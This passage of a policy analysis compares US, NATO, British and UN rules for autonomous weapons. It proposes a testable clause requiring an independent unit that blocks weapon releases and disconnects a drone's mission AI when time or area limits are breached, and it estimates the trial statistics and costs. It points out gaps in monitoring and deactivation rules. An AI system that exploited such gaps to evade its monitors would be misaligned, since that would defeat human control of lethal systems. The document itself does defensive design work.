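The Pentagon could revise the directive in two ways to speed up new weapons. It could shorten the senior review but keep the rule that a weapon must stop or ask an operator when it cannot stay within its limits. Or it could weaken that rule, which would remove the directive's nearest equivalent to a trigger condition. Only the second change would alter what designers have to build, although a shorter review would make it easier for a poor design to be approved.

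### The bills in Congress

On 8 June Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill that would turn much of the directive into law (Coons and Reed, 2026). The two texts share many sentences, but some of the differences affect who can stop a weapon and when.

| Point | Directive 3000.09 | Coons–Reed bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who must be able to deactivate a system that misbehaves | The governable principle does not specify | Human operators |
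| What happens if a weapon cannot keep to its limits | It must stop or ask the operator | It must stop or ask if its designers did not build it to keep to them |
| Supervised weapons that intercept sudden or massed attacks on equipment or bases | Exempt from the senior review | Exempt from the review and from the rule on deactivation |
| How long an approval lasts | Until the weapon or its use changes substantially | Three years |
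| Independent monitor or list of trigger conditions | None | None |

The bill improves on the governable principle by giving people the means to intervene, so a designer could not satisfy the bill with an AI that polices itself. It would also require personnel to "consistently monitor" deployed weapons that use AI, but it would not require them to have a separate source of information.

The bill's limits on time and area are looser than the directive's because its drafters joined the two halves of the rule with "or". Read literally, the rule would allow a drone that was designed to stay inside its area but had no way to stop after straying outside. The drafters may not have meant this, since they otherwise copied the passage closely. But the literal wording would not require any provision for a design that doesn't work as intended, which is what a monitor is for.

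The bill also allows a weapon to operate without continuous human monitoring, but only if the Secretary of Defense finds it safer and more reliable for its task than alternatives under constant supervision. The Secretary must also notify the congressional defence committees, any of which can object within 30 days. This exception could favour a weapon with a well-tested automatic monitor over one that relies on a tired operator. It could also favour a weapon with neither such a monitor nor an operator, since the bill doesn't specify what evidence the Secretary needs.

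In June the Senate Armed Services Committee added language based largely on this bill to its draft of the annual defence authorisation act. MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms* gives the vote as 18–9. According to Liang, the committee's text requires methods of intervention or termination and "fail-safe mechanisms to enable manual control". Weapons would also have to give their controllers adequate monitoring data and record how they selected targets.

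The fail-safe provision comes closer to separability than anything in the directive, because a person can take manual control only if the weapon still works without the AI. It suits an aircraft with a working radio link. Nobody could take over a jammed drone, so its fail-safe would have to be automatic, such as a timer that disarms the warhead. The provision also does not specify what should happen if the fault is in the radio or flight software that manual control depends on.

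The committee would set up a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Another section would have the Pentagon assess how AI affects essential military skills, which would include those staff need when they switch off Maven. The Pentagon's operational test office would have to check that weapons work as expected, although this year's budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds.

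The House version leaves more to the Pentagon's discretion. It would require the department to update the directive and consider many of the same issues. The House passed its bill on 22 July. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the bill includes a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. A Senate vote to begin debate had failed eight days before the House passed its bill.

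By early December congressional leaders were settling a combined text. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that they expected to release it within days. It was not yet clear which provisions on autonomous weapons had survived. Incident reporting probably had the best chance, because both chambers had proposed a version of it. Only the Senate committee had proposed the details on intervention and manual control.

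### NATO, Britain and the United Nations

NATO's principle of governability, part of its 2021 AI strategy, is close to the American one and calls for the ability to take steps "such as disengagement or deactivation" when a system shows unintended behaviour. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, calls on states to adopt safeguards against failures and gives "disengaging or deactivating deployed systems" as an example. Both texts present deactivation as an option, so a state could argue that another response is enough. Neither text is legally binding, calls for an independent monitor or gives a measurable condition for intervening.

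Britain's JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive on dependable AI, is broader than Directive 3000.09 because it is not confined to weapons. It would therefore cover software like Maven. It implements principles that the ministry adopted in 2022, including one that AI-enabled systems must be "demonstrably reliable, robust and secure". That principle concerns the quality of the AI itself, a focus that Bloomfield and Rushby call the trustworthiness perspective. A designer could use a monitor as part of the evidence that a system meets this principle, but the principle does not require one.

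The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons take place under the same convention that sets the limits for mine timers. In 2023 the group of government experts agreed that, to comply with the law of war, states should limit the types of target these weapons can engage and the duration, geographical scope and scale of their operation, among other measures. The group's later work on a draft text builds on these limits. A simple device can check duration and area, so these limits are easier to turn into trigger conditions than a general duty to deactivate systems that misbehave.

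The mine protocol sets maximum failure rates, which anyone with a sample of mines can test. The experts' 2023 conclusions contain no such figure for an autonomous weapon's limits, so a state could report that its drones have a geofence without having to show how often it works.

### Flexible wording or testable requirements

One argument for flexible wording is that weapons differ too much for a single rule. Holding fire may be safe for a drone but fatal for an air-defence battery. A rule written for aircraft might require manual control, which is impossible for a torpedo with no communication link. The directive itself warns against too much caution. It defines minimising failures as reducing them to an acceptable level, and rules out achieving the lowest possible risk by "never engaging targets".

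Technology also changes faster than policy. Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that lawmakers can write a policy and find it outdated six months later. Michael Horowitz, whose job as a Pentagon official in 2022 was to update the directive, says its drafters made it adaptable for this reason. He is not very worried about the new revision because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons, but he sees an opportunity for Congress to write a requirement for human judgment into law.

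Delay can also harm troops who are waiting for a defence against drones. In a memo on counter-drone weapons signed on 28 September 2026, Hegseth told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapons. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that the military services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. This saves time without removing the original review. However, it would be a mistake for officials to overlook how much a new environment can change an AI's behaviour.

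These are good arguments against setting one threshold for every weapon, but weaker ones against requiring each weapon to have its own. Liang notes that "appropriate levels of human judgment" has lacked a clear definition, and the Senate's bill does not say what that judgment would involve either. Two programme offices could build very different safeguards and both claim to comply, and a tester would have no basis for failing either. There is also no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means, which is the starting point of *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026). A requirement that applied to any armed uncrewed aircraft would avoid much of that dispute.

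Testable requirements can also speed up development, as the fixed limits of the X-62A's safety trips did. If an independent monitor prevents the worst outcomes, officials have less reason to review the whole aircraft each time developers retrain its AI.

One solution is for the rule to require every programme to state a trigger condition, a maximum reaction time, a fallback state and a test, but to let each programme set its own numbers. A programme could keep its thresholds secret so that an enemy would not know how to trigger them. But someone outside the programme would have to approve the numbers, because a manager under pressure to finish on time could choose thresholds that any design would pass.

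### An example of a testable clause

The following clause is an illustration for a large armed drone, such as a Collaborative Combat Aircraft:

1. The aircraft must carry a unit that measures time and position without using the mission AI's sensors, software or processor.
2. Within one second of the aircraft reaching its boundary margin, or of its authorised time running out, the unit must block further weapon releases and disconnect the mission AI from the flight controls.
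3. The aircraft must then complete a stated fallback manoeuvre with the mission AI switched off.
4. The programme must demonstrate all this in 300 consecutive flight trials without a failure, including at least 100 with false satellite signals. Testers choose the moment of each trial and do not warn the operator.

A tester can answer each part with yes or no. The number of trials determines how much a pass would prove. If the safeguard failed 1% of the time, the chance of 300 successes in a row would be

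0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

A pass would therefore give about 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1% in conditions like those in the trials. The 100 trials with false signals would support a weaker claim, that the failure rate is below about 3% under that kind of deception.

The cost depends on the aircraft, so the figures here are assumptions. If each flight costs $30,000 and has room for four trials, the programme needs 75 flights, which would cost $2.25 million and take 25 days at three flights a day. If each unit costs $100,000, fitting it to 150 aircraft adds $15 million. Proving a stricter limit, a failure rate below one in 1,000, with the same confidence would take about 3,000 trials, which would cost $22.5 million and take 250 days. Testers could do many of those trials on the ground with the real unit connected to a simulated aircraft, though they would learn less about the fallback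 manoeuvre.

False trips might be the largest drawback. If each unit trips wrongly once in 200 flight hours and each of the 150 aircraft flies one four-hour mission a day, the fleet would fly 600 hours and lose about three missions a day, or one in 50. A commander might accept that on a patrol near a neutral border but not when defending a base. The clause could let commanders widen the boundary or lengthen the authorised time, provided they do so before take-off and record the change.

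Developers would not have to repeat the trials each time they retrained the mission AI, as long as the unit, the flight software and the connections between them stayed the same. This would make the clause cheaper to comply with over the life of an aircraft whose AI changes every few weeks. But the clause would not prevent an attack on the wrong vehicle inside the permitted area and time.

The same clause would make little sense for a short-range drone that costs a few hundred dollars, because the monitoring unit could cost more than the drone. A version for such weapons might require only a separate clock that disarms the warhead when the authorised time runs out. If each trial used up a $500 drone, 300 trials would cost $150,000, or at most $1.50 per drone for an army that buys at least 100,000 of them.
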